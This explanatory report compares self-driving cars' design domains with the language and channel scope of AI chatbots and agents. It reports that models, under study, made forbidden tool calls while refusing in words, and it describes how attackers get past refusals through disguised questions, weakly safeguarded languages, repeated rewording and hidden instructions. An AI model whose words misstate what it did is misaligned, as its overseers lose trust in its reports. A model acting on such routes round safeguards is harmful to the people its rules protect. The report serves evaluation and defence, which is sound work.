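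The main test measured recall, the share of images in which a model named the right condition. Recall doesn't show how often a model reports a condition that isn't there, which matters a great deal when the condition is rare. A test on another dataset measured these false reports. Christensen and colleagues' objection that a learned detector needs its own design domain applies here too, because a model that does well on clear midday photographs may misjudge a wet road at night.

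### The same steps for a message

A chatbot whose developer has declared a scope of 40 languages faces the same three steps. The channel is usually easy to detect because the developer's software already handles typed text, images and audio differently. The language may not be as easy to detect.

A developer can detect a text's language with a language identifier, a program that assigns a language based on the characters and words. Short messages contain little evidence for it to use. For example, the single word "gift" could be English for a present, German for poison or Swedish for "married".

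When languages are closely related, it can be impossible to tell whether a message is inside the domain. "Aap kaise hain?" means "How are you?" in both Hindi and Urdu, and people write it the same way in Latin letters. If the developer lists Hindi but not Urdu, the message is both inside and outside the domain, and a better language identifier would not change that.

Messages that mix languages cause trouble for any language identifier that has to choose one. In *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024) let identifiers give a sentence several labels, so a sentence in English and Hindi could count as both. They tested three models and concluded that no current approach was adequate.

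Once the identifier has produced its labels, the developer needs a rule for deciding whether a message is in scope. One borrowed word should not put a message out of scope, but three paragraphs in an unlisted language presumably should. A request in English to translate a Tamil letter could be classified either way. Other messages resemble the hiking trail. English typed backwards is still English, so it satisfies a rule that lists English, but the developer probably never tested it.

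Action can fail even when the other two steps succeed, which is close to what happened on the flooded road. A developer's system could correctly identify a message as Tamil, find that Tamil is off the list, and still pass the message to the model without changing anything about the reply.

In many products, the model is the only check on whether an input is inside the domain. Its developer might instruct it to answer only messages in certain languages, and the same neural network then identifies the language and decides whether to answer. If the model answers a message in an unlisted language, the developer can't easily tell whether it misidentified the language or identified it correctly and answered anyway.

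Some cars are moving in the same direction, toward "end-to-end" driving systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Japan asked the UN group to consider these systems in October 2026. The concerns recorded by GlobalAutoRegs include that people have limited insight into how such a system reaches its decisions, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It was already hard to separate detection from action in the Bay Area incidents, and it may be harder in a car of this kind.

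### Why rare conditions cause so many false alarms

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if the condition is rare. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, and 5,000 of them (0.5 percent) are outside its declared scope. A check catches 95 percent of those messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It catches 4,750 out-of-scope messages and misses 250, but it also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 messages that are in scope. Only about a third of its 14,700 alarms are correct.

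The table shows what happens when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Case | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |
| The check catches 99% instead of 95% | 4,950 | 9,950 | 33% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 4,750 | 995 | 83% |
| 5% of messages are out of scope instead of 0.5% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |

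The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the false alarm rate and only slightly on the share of out-of-scope messages caught. A developer who reports only the share caught has therefore left out the more important number.

The false alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Suppose that 50,000 of the in-scope messages mix Hindi and English, and that the check wrongly flags 15 percent of them. Those messages would account for 7,500 of the 9,950 false alarms. The check would wrongly flag only about 0.26 percent of the other 945,000 messages, and the overall false alarm rate would still be 1 percent.

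*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes identifiers trained for up to 1,629 languages. On test data, they did about as well as earlier identifiers, which averaged above 90 percent. But when people checked the text these identifiers had collected from the web, only around 5 percent of it was in the right language for many of the less widely used languages.

One reason was the amount of English on the web. If even a tiny fraction of it is mislabeled as a small language, it can outnumber the genuine text in that language. Filters based on word lists, along with a more powerful kind of model, raised the median share of correct text from 5.5 percent to 71.2 percent. The study is six years old and language identifiers have improved, but false positives can still outnumber correct detections in any check for something rare.

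Designers of self-driving cars also have to accept some missed floods or some needless stops. Impassable floods are rare and puddles are common. A car that stopped for every puddle would block traffic, and stopping in a lane where others are driving at 40 miles an hour can also be dangerous.

### What a second check can add

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. In the invented example, such a check with the same accuracy, run only on the 14,700 flagged messages, would confirm about 4,510 of the 4,750 correct alarms and repeat about 100 of the 9,950 false ones. About 98 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

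Vehicles can come fairly close to telling when they have left their domain. A camera may mistake a shiny dry road for a wet one, but the weather service won't be wrong for the same reason. A map can show that a road lies in a dip. A city may know about a road closure days ahead. Waymo described the Phoenix construction zones as pre-planned, so in principle the information was available before any car reached the ramp.

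These sources are useful only if somebody connects them to the car. They can also fail at the same time. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, as seven did on May 18.

A text system has much less to compare. A second language identifier receives the same message as the first, was probably trained on similar data, and is likely to fail on the same four words. Asking the model itself would also be least reliable where users most need the check, because a model tends to be worst at recognizing the languages it was trained on least, and its answers are most likely to be poor in those same languages.

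A developer can use some evidence from outside the message, such as the user's phone language, country and earlier messages, but this is evidence about the user rather than the message. A Tamil speaker in Chennai may have a phone set to English and write to a chatbot in either language, and a tourist may paste in a menu in a language that matches none of the settings. Rainfall figures for a street predict flooding there much better than these signals predict the language of a message.

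### How much of the contrast remains

Vehicles and AI systems are both good at telling that they have left their domain in clear cases and bad at it in unclear ones. Waymo's cars missed closure signs, and one of them detected a flood but drove on. A chatbot can identify the language of a long message in French or Japanese fairly easily, and the software around it can reliably tell whether the user sent text or audio.

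In some ways the chatbot has the easier task. A car at 40 miles an hour covers almost 60 feet every second, so a late decision may be useless, but a chatbot can hold a message for a second or two while other programs examine it. If a language identifier can't determine whether a message is in Malay or Indonesian, the chatbot can also ask the user, who almost certainly knows. In the invented example that would mean 14,700 questions, or one for every 68 messages, which might be tolerable.

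A vehicle's check for rain can be tested against a scale in millimeters, but no comparable scale exists for a language check. Any boundary for mixed languages will be partly arbitrary, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a message has crossed it.

The other difference is where the evidence comes from. When a car's sensor readings are doubtful, Waymo can consult maps and weather data, and it can keep the car off the road. When a chatbot's language check is doubtful, the best independent source is the person who wrote the message. That works well if the person wants the chatbot to understand, but badly if they wrote the message to make the check fail.

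## Who chooses the conditions: weather, users and attackers

The third assumption behind the design domain is that nobody chooses the conditions to cause failure. This holds for rain and fog, but people choose the language and channel of every message they send to a chatbot. Most choose for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's weaknesses, but a few look for those weaknesses, and past use is a poor guide to what these attackers will do.

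### The average and the worst case

Suppose a developer divides a chatbot's use into three conditions and knows how often the chatbot fails in each. A failure is an answer that breaks the developer's rules. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Share of requests | Failure rate | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages, typed | 95% | 0.1% | 950 |
| Less used languages, typed | 4.9% | 0.5% | 245 |
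| One rare language, spoken | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |
| All requests | 100% | about 0.14% | 1,395 |

The average weights each condition by its share of use, as a fleet's overall failure rate does. Someone who wants the chatbot to fail has no reason to send requests in these proportions. If they know about the third condition, they can send every request there and make the chatbot fail 20 percent of the time, more than 140 times the average rate. For such a user, only the highest failure rate matters, whatever that condition's share of use.

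Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each try independently has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. In the widely used languages, an attacker would need about 1,115 tries for the same chance.

A developer who judges the chatbot by its average failure rate has little reason to fix the third condition. Removing every failure there lowers the average from 0.14 to 0.12 percent. Halving the failure rate in the widely used languages lowers it to 0.09 percent, which spares ordinary users more failures but leaves the attacker's success rate at 20 percent. A random sample of 3,000 requests also has a 55 percent chance of containing no failures from the third condition.

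The average can also change when the chatbot doesn't. If word of the weakness spreads and attackers send 10,000 extra requests in the rare language, the overall failure rate rises to 0.34 percent.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways of modeling risk. Accidental failures stay fairly stable over time, so a large enough dataset gives reasonable estimates of how likely they are. Attackers keep changing their methods, and a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls its trigger. Security engineers therefore prefer to model the worst case.

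The worst case is harder to measure than the average because finding it requires testing every condition, including any that users invent. Testers can report only the worst case they have found so far.

Attackers also have to find the weak condition. Trying each of the 280 conditions counted earlier five times would take 1,400 messages. A script could send these easily, but someone typing by hand would need most of a week.

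The 67 percent figure holds only if the five tries are independent, which is doubtful. If the outcome depends only on the request, 20 percent of requests always work and the rest never do, so repeating one request five times still gives a 20 percent chance of success. An attacker who rewords the request after each refusal may do better than 67 percent, while one whose account the developer suspends after the second refusal will do worse.

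### Plain and disguised questions

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured the effect of trying to get past a chatbot's limits. They set up 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each had written instructions on what to help with, what to refuse and how to decline. In design-domain terms, the instructions define a domain of subjects, and an off-topic question is a domain exit.

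Lei and colleagues tested assistants in English, Chinese and Hindi. In each language, an assistant received 50 questions that it should answer, 3,351 factual questions from existing tests on unrelated subjects, and a disguised version of each off-topic question that asked for the same information. They tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in all three languages and six closed models in English.

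The table gives results for five of the open-weight models, in percent.

| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused, English | Disguised questions refused, English | Disguised questions refused, Hindi | Legitimate questions answered, English | Legitimate questions answered, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.32 | 28.70 | 61.57 | 99.05 | 97.62 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 80.42 | 35.82 | 56.22 | 99.32 | 98.86 |
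| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.73 | 4.21 | 20.31 | 99.62 | 98.57 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 94.22 | 18.21 | 18.30 | 73.71 | 71.14 |
| Mistral (24B) | 99.91 | 76.44 | 96.80 | 73.14 | 48.95 |

In English, Qwen-3 (235B) refused almost every plain off-topic question but fewer than a third of the disguised ones. If, for illustration, one off-topic question in a thousand were disguised, the model would refuse 99.25 percent of them overall. A developer who looked only at that average would hardly notice the weakness.

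Surprisingly, all 12 models in the main comparison refused disguised questions more often in Hindi than in English, although the difference was tiny for Gemma-3 (27B). Some models refused more questions of every kind in Hindi. Mistral (24B), for example, answered 73 percent of legitimate questions in English and only 49 percent in Hindi. A general rise in refusals doesn't explain the result for Qwen-3 (235B), which still answered nearly all legitimate questions in Hindi.

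The researchers translated the disguised questions from English, which may have weakened the disguise. Still, the results suggest that an attacker's best condition is not always a rare language. Here it was often English, which developers probably test most.

Some of the closed models did much better, so the gap between plain and disguised off-topic questions isn't inevitable. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.90 percent of the plain questions and 99.19 percent of the disguised ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95 percent of both. GPT-5 refused 98.38 percent of the plain questions but 63.35 percent of the disguised ones.

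A high score on a fixed set of disguised questions does not establish how a model performs in the worst case. Lei and colleagues found another disguise that got leading closed models to answer a coding question outside the assistant's subject, and they withheld the details.

A smaller experiment bears on whether a model's refusals are independent of one another. The researchers asked a human resources assistant a disguised question that the model was likely to answer, then asked others in the same conversation. Llama-3.3 (70B) had refused 68.92 percent of disguised questions to this assistant, but it refused only 2.79 percent after answering the first one. For Phi-4 (15B), the refusal rate fell from 66.69 to 8.28 percent.

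This matters a lot to someone who wants several answers. At Llama's original refusal rate, five independent disguised questions would all succeed about 0.3 percent of the time. If the first success lowers the refusal rate to 2.79 percent for the other four, all five would succeed about 28 percent of the time. The experiment doesn't measure whether a refusal makes the next try harder, so the 67 percent figure remains uncertain.

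One defense that worked well for some models was a reminder after each question, telling the model to return to its instructions. It raised Llama's refusal of disguised English questions from 4.21 to 85.43 percent and only slightly reduced its answers to legitimate ones. But with the same reminder, Mistral's rate of answering legitimate Hindi questions fell from 66.57 to 18.57 percent. The disguises in these tests were designed without the reminder in mind, and an attacker who knew about it could look for others.

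The off-topic questions were harmless. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and they treat this as a sign that its other safeguards may fail too. But developers may train a model much harder to refuse help with weapons than to refuse history questions in a bank's assistant, so these percentages don't directly apply to dangerous requests.

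### Cones on hoods

People also interfere with driverless cars on purpose. In 2023 an anonymous group in San Francisco, Safe Street Rebel, protested against robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. KQED, a local public broadcaster, described two masked people running up to a car and setting a cone on it. The car's lights flashed orange, and it did not move.

A group of protesters used traffic cones to immobilize driverless cars dozens of times in a few months, according to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023). The group also invited others to join in. Fortune (2023) reported that the campaign, called the "Week of Cone", came shortly before a hearing at which regulators were expected to let Waymo and Cruise run driverless cabs around the clock. Cruise said that deliberately obstructing its cars could cause congestion. Neither company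 answered questions about why the cones stopped the cars, according to Connecticut Public (2023).

Driverless cars often pass cones on the road, but a cone almost never lands on a hood by accident. An estimate based on earlier driving would have put the frequency close to zero. Dozens of cases followed because people had a reason to put cones on hoods, just as the rare language in the invented example became common once attackers learned about it.

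The cone campaign did fairly limited damage because someone had to go out into the street for every car, and the cars stopped rather than crashed. Attackers who reach vehicles through software can do more damage. BSI's *PAS 11281* (2018), a British code of practice on vehicle security and safety, warns that vehicles of a common design often share vulnerabilities, so an attacker may reach many of them at once.

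Attacking a chatbot is more like attacking a vehicle's software than tampering with its hood. If a phrasing gets past a model's safeguards, anyone can copy it and try it on the same model from home.

### Separate standards for accidents and attacks

Car makers handle accidents and attacks under different standards. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on how Chinese engineers should translate "safety" and "security", describes safety as protection against harm that a system does to its environment, and security as protection against harm that the environment does to the system. For AI, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two by intent, with safety covering unintended failures and security covering deliberate attacks.

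ISO 21448 is a safety standard that covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because engineers specified a function badly or a sensor can't do what the function requires. Its scope includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use (ISO, 2022).

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, says that misuse in an earlier version of the standard covered misunderstanding, laziness or mistakes, but not malice. One of the report's examples of foreseeable misuse is a person walking on a road where pedestrians are prohibited. The engineers still have to make sure that the car detects that person.

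Deliberate attacks come under *ISO/SAE 21434* (2021), which covers cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system before they apply for a vehicle's approval. *ISO/SAE 21434* sets no requirements specific to autonomous vehicles or road infrastructure, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026).

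Someone who puts a cone on a self-driving car's hood is neither making a mistake nor breaking into the car's electronics, so the act doesn't fit neatly under either standard. A company can still plan for such acts in its safety case. Koopman and Fratrik's list of things that a self-driving car might meet includes attempted carjackings, so engineers sometimes list hostile acts among operating conditions, though listing them doesn't help predict how often people will commit them.

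The two kinds of work overlap. HORIBA MIRA notes that a vehicle's cybersecurity risk may depend on its design domain, and that a fleet of identical vehicles in one small area could increase the impact of an attack. It recommends that a vehicle remain safe if it loses wireless signals or receives corrupted ones, whether by accident or through an attack. A NHTSA list in the same report gives flooding and a "debilitating cyber attack" as examples of catastrophic events that a car should respond to.

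A car that loses its satellite position may need the same response whether the cause is a tunnel or someone jamming the signal. But past driving gives the company a good estimate of how often its cars will enter tunnels, and a much worse one of how often someone will jam their signals.

The separation works for cars largely because attackers can't control most conditions in a design domain. They can't make it rain or get dark early, so engineers can estimate weather risks from exposure and analyze attacks separately. With a chatbot, the language of a message is an operating condition that an attacker can change at will. Translation software makes this easy, even for someone who speaks only English. A developer can still do two analyses, but both have to cover languages and channels.

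Parts of AI research have also treated accidental failures and deliberate attacks separately. Qi and colleagues cite a US National Science Foundation program on safe systems that learn from data, which excluded research on defending those systems against adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a different program for that research. Qi and colleagues argue that risk management has to cover both.

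### What a threat model adds

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, with what access, skill and effort. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe five kinds of attacker who might tamper with a vehicle's electronics:

- the owner, who has unlimited time and can buy spare parts;
- a workshop with the vehicle for hours or days;
- an unauthorized person with access for minutes or hours;
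- an analyst who buys the same component and studies it in a laboratory;
- a remote attacker who can already run code on the vehicle.

ISO/SAE 21434 then bases the risk on two ratings, one for how bad the impact would be and one for feasibility, meaning how easy the attack is to carry out. The standard doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but one of its examples, which Breier and Hou reproduce, adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low feasibility. An attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to six months (17) with specialized equipment (4) scores 27, assuming the other factors add nothing.

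None of these factors measures how often an attack happens, so an attack that nobody has ever tried can still be rated highly feasible. When several routes lead to the same harm, the standard's example uses the highest rating among them, so the rating stays high as long as one easy route remains. Vehicle engineers therefore already use worst-case reasoning, though not as part of the design domain.

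For example, someone could use a public chatbot and translation software to make a request in a language the model handles badly. This takes less than a day and requires no expertise, only public knowledge and an ordinary computer, and the chatbot is always available. The attack scores 0 on the vehicle scale. Even if it needed an expert's skills and a month of work, it would score 10, which is still in the band for the most feasible attacks. The scale was made for car parts, so the exact scores mean little for a chatbot, but the five factors apply well enough.

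A threat model for a chatbot would have to specify the attacker's access and number of tries as well as their skill. Some attackers have a free account, others have direct access to the model through its programming interface, and others can only place text on a web page or in a document that the model may read later. In the invented example, an attacker succeeds 67 percent of the time with five independent tries and about 96 percent of the time with 14. A developer's claim that its model resists attack therefore means little unless the developer states how many tries the attackers had, and in which languages and channels.

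Such claims also go out of date faster than claims about weather. BSI recommends reviewing assurance cases (structured arguments like safety cases) every year, and more often when threats change rapidly.

### Speakers and attackers

The analogy with weather holds for people who write to a chatbot in their first language. Someone who writes in Tamil for this reason has about as little choice over the language as a driver has over the rain. The share of messages in Tamil changes slowly, and Tamil speakers don't switch to whatever language the model handles worst. A developer can therefore measure the model's failure rate in Tamil and expect a similar rate next month if the model stays the same. A design domain with a separate failure rate for each language is useful to these users, because a good average doesn't help someone who speaks only a language that the model handles badly.

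Many bilingual people choose which language to use with a chatbot. Someone may write in English because the chatbot's answers in Tamil are worse, much as a driver takes a road on higher ground after heavy rain. This lowers the risk, whereas an attacker who finds that the chatbot's safeguards are weaker in Tamil raises it by choosing Tamil.

The analogy fails for attackers, who have no reason to stay within a developer's declared scope. Publishing that scope may even help them find where testing has been thin. They can also combine languages and channels in ways that no ordinary user would, so the developer's logs may contain no examples of the condition that matters most.

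Some people fall between ordinary users and attackers. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who give a model hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and link this behavior to the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Another example is a nurse who asks a legitimate question about overdoses, is refused, and rewords it or tries another language until the chatbot answers. The nurse may look just like an attacker in the developer's logs.

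A message doesn't show why someone wrote it, so treating a rare language as a sign of attack would mostly affect people who speak it. Suppose attackers send 20 of the 1,000 rare-language requests in the invented example. Blocking the language would turn away 980 ordinary requests, some from people who speak no other language. It would also cut the failure rate that attackers can exploit from 20 percent to 0.5 percent, the next highest, which is a real gain if the answers they want are dangerous.

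Qi and colleagues recommend evaluating safeguards separately against accidents and against attacks, because a safeguard that attackers can get around may still prevent accidental harm. For Qwen-3 (235B) in English, that means reporting both the refusal rate for plain off-topic questions and the much lower rate for disguised ones. The first rate is useful to a bank worried about customers who stray off topic, but a bank worried about deliberate misuse needs the second, and should expect some attackers to find better disguises than the researchers did.

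## Models that work in languages and channels they do not declare

The fourth assumption behind the design domain is that a system is of little use outside it, so people will not use it beyond its declared limits. This holds for robotaxis but not for general-purpose AI models. A developer may list a dozen supported languages for a chatbot, but users may still get good answers in dozens of others.

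### Three ranges

For a model, it helps to separate three ranges of languages and modalities:

- **Declared scope:** the languages and modalities that the developer says the model supports or that the developer tested.
- **Competence range:** all those in which the model can in fact give useful answers, declared or not.
- **Safeguarded range:** those in which somebody has shown that refusals and filters work.

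The declared scope is a statement in a document that a developer can shorten in a minute. The competence range comes from training, mostly on large amounts of text, and can include languages that nobody planned to support. The safeguarded range depends on the developer's safety training and later testing.

A vehicle outside its domain mostly does harm by driving badly, so better driving reduces the harm. A chatbot can do harm the same way, for instance by telling a patient the wrong dose in a language it barely knows, but it can also do harm by working well. Someone planning a fraud may get a clear and correct answer in a language where the model's refusals are weak, and a more skilled model would give that person a better answer.

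The misuse hazard is therefore the part of the competence range outside the safeguarded range, regardless of the declared scope.

Suppose a developer declares 12 languages, the model is competent in 60, and tests have shown that its safeguards work in 9 of those 60. The hazard covers the other 51 languages, and it would still cover 51 if the developer cut the declared list to 9. If the model can also handle all 60 languages in images and audio, and the tests covered only typed text, the hazard covers 171 of the 180 combinations of language and channel.

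These counts probably overstate the danger, since the safeguards may work in many languages that nobody has tested. The 51 languages are the ones in which the developer can't rule out misuse. A short list also has some value, because honest users can learn from it that answers in other languages may be poor.

In practice, neither range has a clear boundary. A model may refuse most harmful requests in a language and give only partly useful answers to the rest. The figures in this table are invented.

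| Language | Harmful requests refused | Useful answers among the rest | Harmful requests that get a useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known to the model, well tested | 99% | 95% | about 1% |
| Fairly well known, never tested | 80% | 70% | 14% |
| Barely known | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| The same barely known language, after the next model learns it | 40% | 80% | 48% |

The model's refusals are weakest in the language it barely knows, but that language is less dangerous than the one it knows fairly well because the model's answers there are mostly useless. When the developer releases a better model, those answers become useful, and the hazard in that language rises from 3 to 48 percent, even if the refusals are as good as before and the developer has never mentioned the language.

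### What developers declare

Some developers name the languages their models support, and others only describe a model as multilingual. Both kinds of model appear in two joint tests by AI safety institutes and similar public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the institutes' test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. One developer officially supports several languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean. The other officially lists only English, although its model shows ability in other languages.

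Neither developer lists Cantonese, which has more than 85 million native speakers, as a supported language. Both models seemed to understand Cantonese prompts, but they rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English to 50 percent of the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to 42 percent. The other replied in English to 3 percent, in Mandarin to 43 percent and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin to 42 percent.

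So a model may read a language much better than it writes it. A Cantonese speaker who knows no English would find the first model nearly useless half the time, but someone trying to get a forbidden answer might accept a reply in English. For assessing misuse, the competence range has to include every language the model can read, even those it writes badly.

The institutes later tested two AI agents in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). One agent runs on a model whose developer claims multilingual capabilities without naming any languages. Of the nine languages tested, the developer of the other supports only English, French and Hindi.

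A claim of general multilingual ability does not limit the languages a model is meant to handle. Under ISO's rule on broad categories, "multilingual" would cover every language in the world. Similarly, a developer who claimed that a car could drive in any weather would have to justify that claim for hurricanes.

The institutes also used AI models as judges, to decide whether an agent had behaved safely. The developer of one judge says it supports only English, but the institutes used it in all nine languages. Its verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 23 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the language. For the other judge, whose developer claims multilingual abilities without specifying them, the range was 15 to 36 percent. The English-only model is also smaller, which may explain some of the difference. Since professional testers found it reasonable to try a model outside its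 declared scope, ordinary users will presumably do the same.

A developer's own documents can show that it measures skill and safety in different sets of languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for programmers who use Claude models, reports test scores by language. The four scores for Swahili range from 94.0 to 99.2 percent, and the four for Yoruba from 87.0 to 98.5 percent. Scores for Bengali, Indonesian, German and Japanese are also high.

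A standard safety test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview covered none of those six languages. It covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, according to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the appendix to the model's system card (a developer's document describing a model and its safety tests). The comparison is rough, since the skill scores may come from different models and Anthropic may test safety in more languages elsewhere. Still, a model that scores this well in Swahili is clearly competent in it, and the seven-language test doesn't show how well its refusals work in Swahili.

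Safeguards can also vary independently of competence within a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the general-use configuration, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. The two configurations could have the same list of supported languages but very different misuse hazards.

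### Safeguards in ten languages

Vij and colleagues used up to 699 prompts per language: 251 attempts to get around a model's rules, 148 prompts about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless. The institutes translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, although a few languages had only part of the set. Human reviewers judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

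One model gave acceptable replies more than 80 percent of the time in every language, averaging 85.1 percent. The other did so more than 60 percent of the time, averaging 73.7 percent. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. For both models, results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result.

Some differences are larger than the averages show. Both models were weakest against attempts to get around their rules, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points within a category. Someone who chose a model based on its English results could get much weaker safeguards in Swahili.

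On prompts about private information, safety results in English were about 8 percent below those in the best other language for one model and about 14 percent below for the other. Lei and colleagues' results for disguised questions in Hindi also suggest that English is not always the safest language, so a developer can't assume that a model's English results are its best.

In Farsi, where the difference was smaller, the English reply was acceptable and the Farsi one wasn't in 21 of 496 cases. Asked in English what to do about a neighbor who was making unlicensed firearms, a model advised against direct contact and recommended reporting the neighbor to the authorities. In Farsi, it gave similar advice but recommended talking to the neighbor. Most people who ask this are worried rather than malicious, so the bad advice endangers honest users, much as a car does when it drives badly outside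 its domain.

A reply can also count as safe because the model failed to understand the request. One French prompt told a model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first moon landing. The model decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world, which was acceptable under the test's criteria. Refusal tests can therefore make a weak model look well protected in the languages it handles worst. Testers would learn whether a more capable successor obeys the instruction only once it read the question correctly.

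These results are indicative at best, because the institutes mostly ran each prompt once, few people reviewed each language, and both models are about two years old. The AI judge also disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese replies and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Often a reply opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. A developer that relied on such a judge could count Japanese as safeguarded when it wasn't.

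More recent evidence comes from tests of finished products. Singapore AISI's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a challenge in which people from 14 countries used English and regional languages to try to make AI apps leak data. The organizers reported inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages.

### Refusing in words and acting through a tool

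Unlike a chatbot that can only write, an agent can make tool calls, which are instructions to other software, for instance to search a database or send a payment. A model that has learned to refuse in its written replies may not have learned to refuse to make tool calls.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested this with six models in simulated jobs in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law and IT infrastructure. The models had simulated tools that could reach sensitive data, such as patient records. For each job, seven scenarios contained requests for data the model should not retrieve, and two contained legitimate requests. The researchers varied the wording of the requests and the model's instructions, and collected 17,420 usable results in February 2026.

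They scored the tool calls and the written replies separately, using fixed rules to detect attempts at forbidden calls and a search for typical refusal phrases to detect refusals in the final reply. The table shows the results for the harmful scenarios, in percent.

| Model | No forbidden call, ordinary instructions | No forbidden call, instructions that stress safety | Refused in words but made a forbidden call, instructions that stress safety |
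|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 219 cases out of about 4,500. When the instructions encouraged tool use, the rate was much higher for GPT-5.2, which made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases (79 percent) where it refused in words. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7 percent.

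So a tester who read only GPT-5.2's written refusals would have been badly misled about what it did. In earlier attack studies, including two from 2024 that Cartagena and Teixeira cite, models were also induced to do things through tools that they would refuse to do in a chat.

Some of the 219 cases may be less alarming than they sound. The researchers scored only the last reply, so a model could have looked up data it shouldn't have and then declined to pass it on. That is still a failure if the rules forbid looking up the data, but it is better than disclosing it. The tools were also simulated, and the rules flagged 3.8 percent of the legitimate requests as violations (14.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2).

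Claude Sonnet 4.5 led partly because it used tools less. With ordinary instructions, it made no tool calls in 74 percent of interactions, so it could not make a forbidden one in those. In interactions with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. A model that doesn't use the database is safe, but it may not be very useful to the company that bought it.

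Software outside the model can limit the harm from forbidden tool calls. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a program that blocked these calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, but fewer replies contained personal data. With ordinary instructions, the share of replies containing personal data fell by between 6 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 31 (GLM-4.7).

Seah and colleagues tested two tool-using agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages (English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu). Some tasks were openly harmful, some contained hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page, and others were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely. One agent passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 percent.

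Those rates are far below the ones in the institutes' earlier chat test, although the models and tasks were different. They reflect both safety and ability, because an agent could fail a harmless task by mishandling a tool. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the stronger agent. The other agent showed no English advantage, even though its developer lists English, French and Hindi and none of the other six languages. Its declared list was therefore a poor guide to where its safeguards worked.

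With 156 tasks per language, a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks, so the ranking of individual languages means little. The difference between chatting and acting is much larger and appears in both studies. A developer that has tested refusals in typed replies should treat tool calls as a separate part of the safeguarded range.

### How far refusals carry over

The institutes' tests suggest that a model's refusals carry over, at least in part, to languages its developer does not list. The model with only English on its official list gave acceptable replies in other languages at rates close to its English rate. In Cantonese, which neither developer lists, the two models gave unacceptable replies about as often as in English.

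This suggests that a model learns to refuse requests based at least partly on their content, rather than on particular English words. A model that has learned to connect the Korean and English words for "poison" can plausibly apply the same refusal in both languages.

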